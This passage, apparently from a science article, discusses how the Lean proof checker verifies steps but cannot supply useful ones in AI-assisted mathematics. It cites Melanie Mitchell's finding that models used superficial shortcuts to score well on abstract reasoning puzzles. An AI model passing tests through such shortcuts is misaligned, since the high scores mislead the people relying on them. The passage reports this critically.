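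The checker only tests whether a step is valid. Lean would have accepted any number of valid steps that led nowhere, and it would not have suggested theta lifts. The network, with Alpöge's guidance, had to supply the steps that were worth checking. Most questions have no checker, so the network's errors reach the user along with its ideas. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that this is why it matters whether a model is right for the right reason. Her group found that models could use superficial shortcuts to do very well on puzzles designed to test abstract reasoning. A correct answer found that way doesn't show that the model can solve the next puzzle, where the shortcut may not work.
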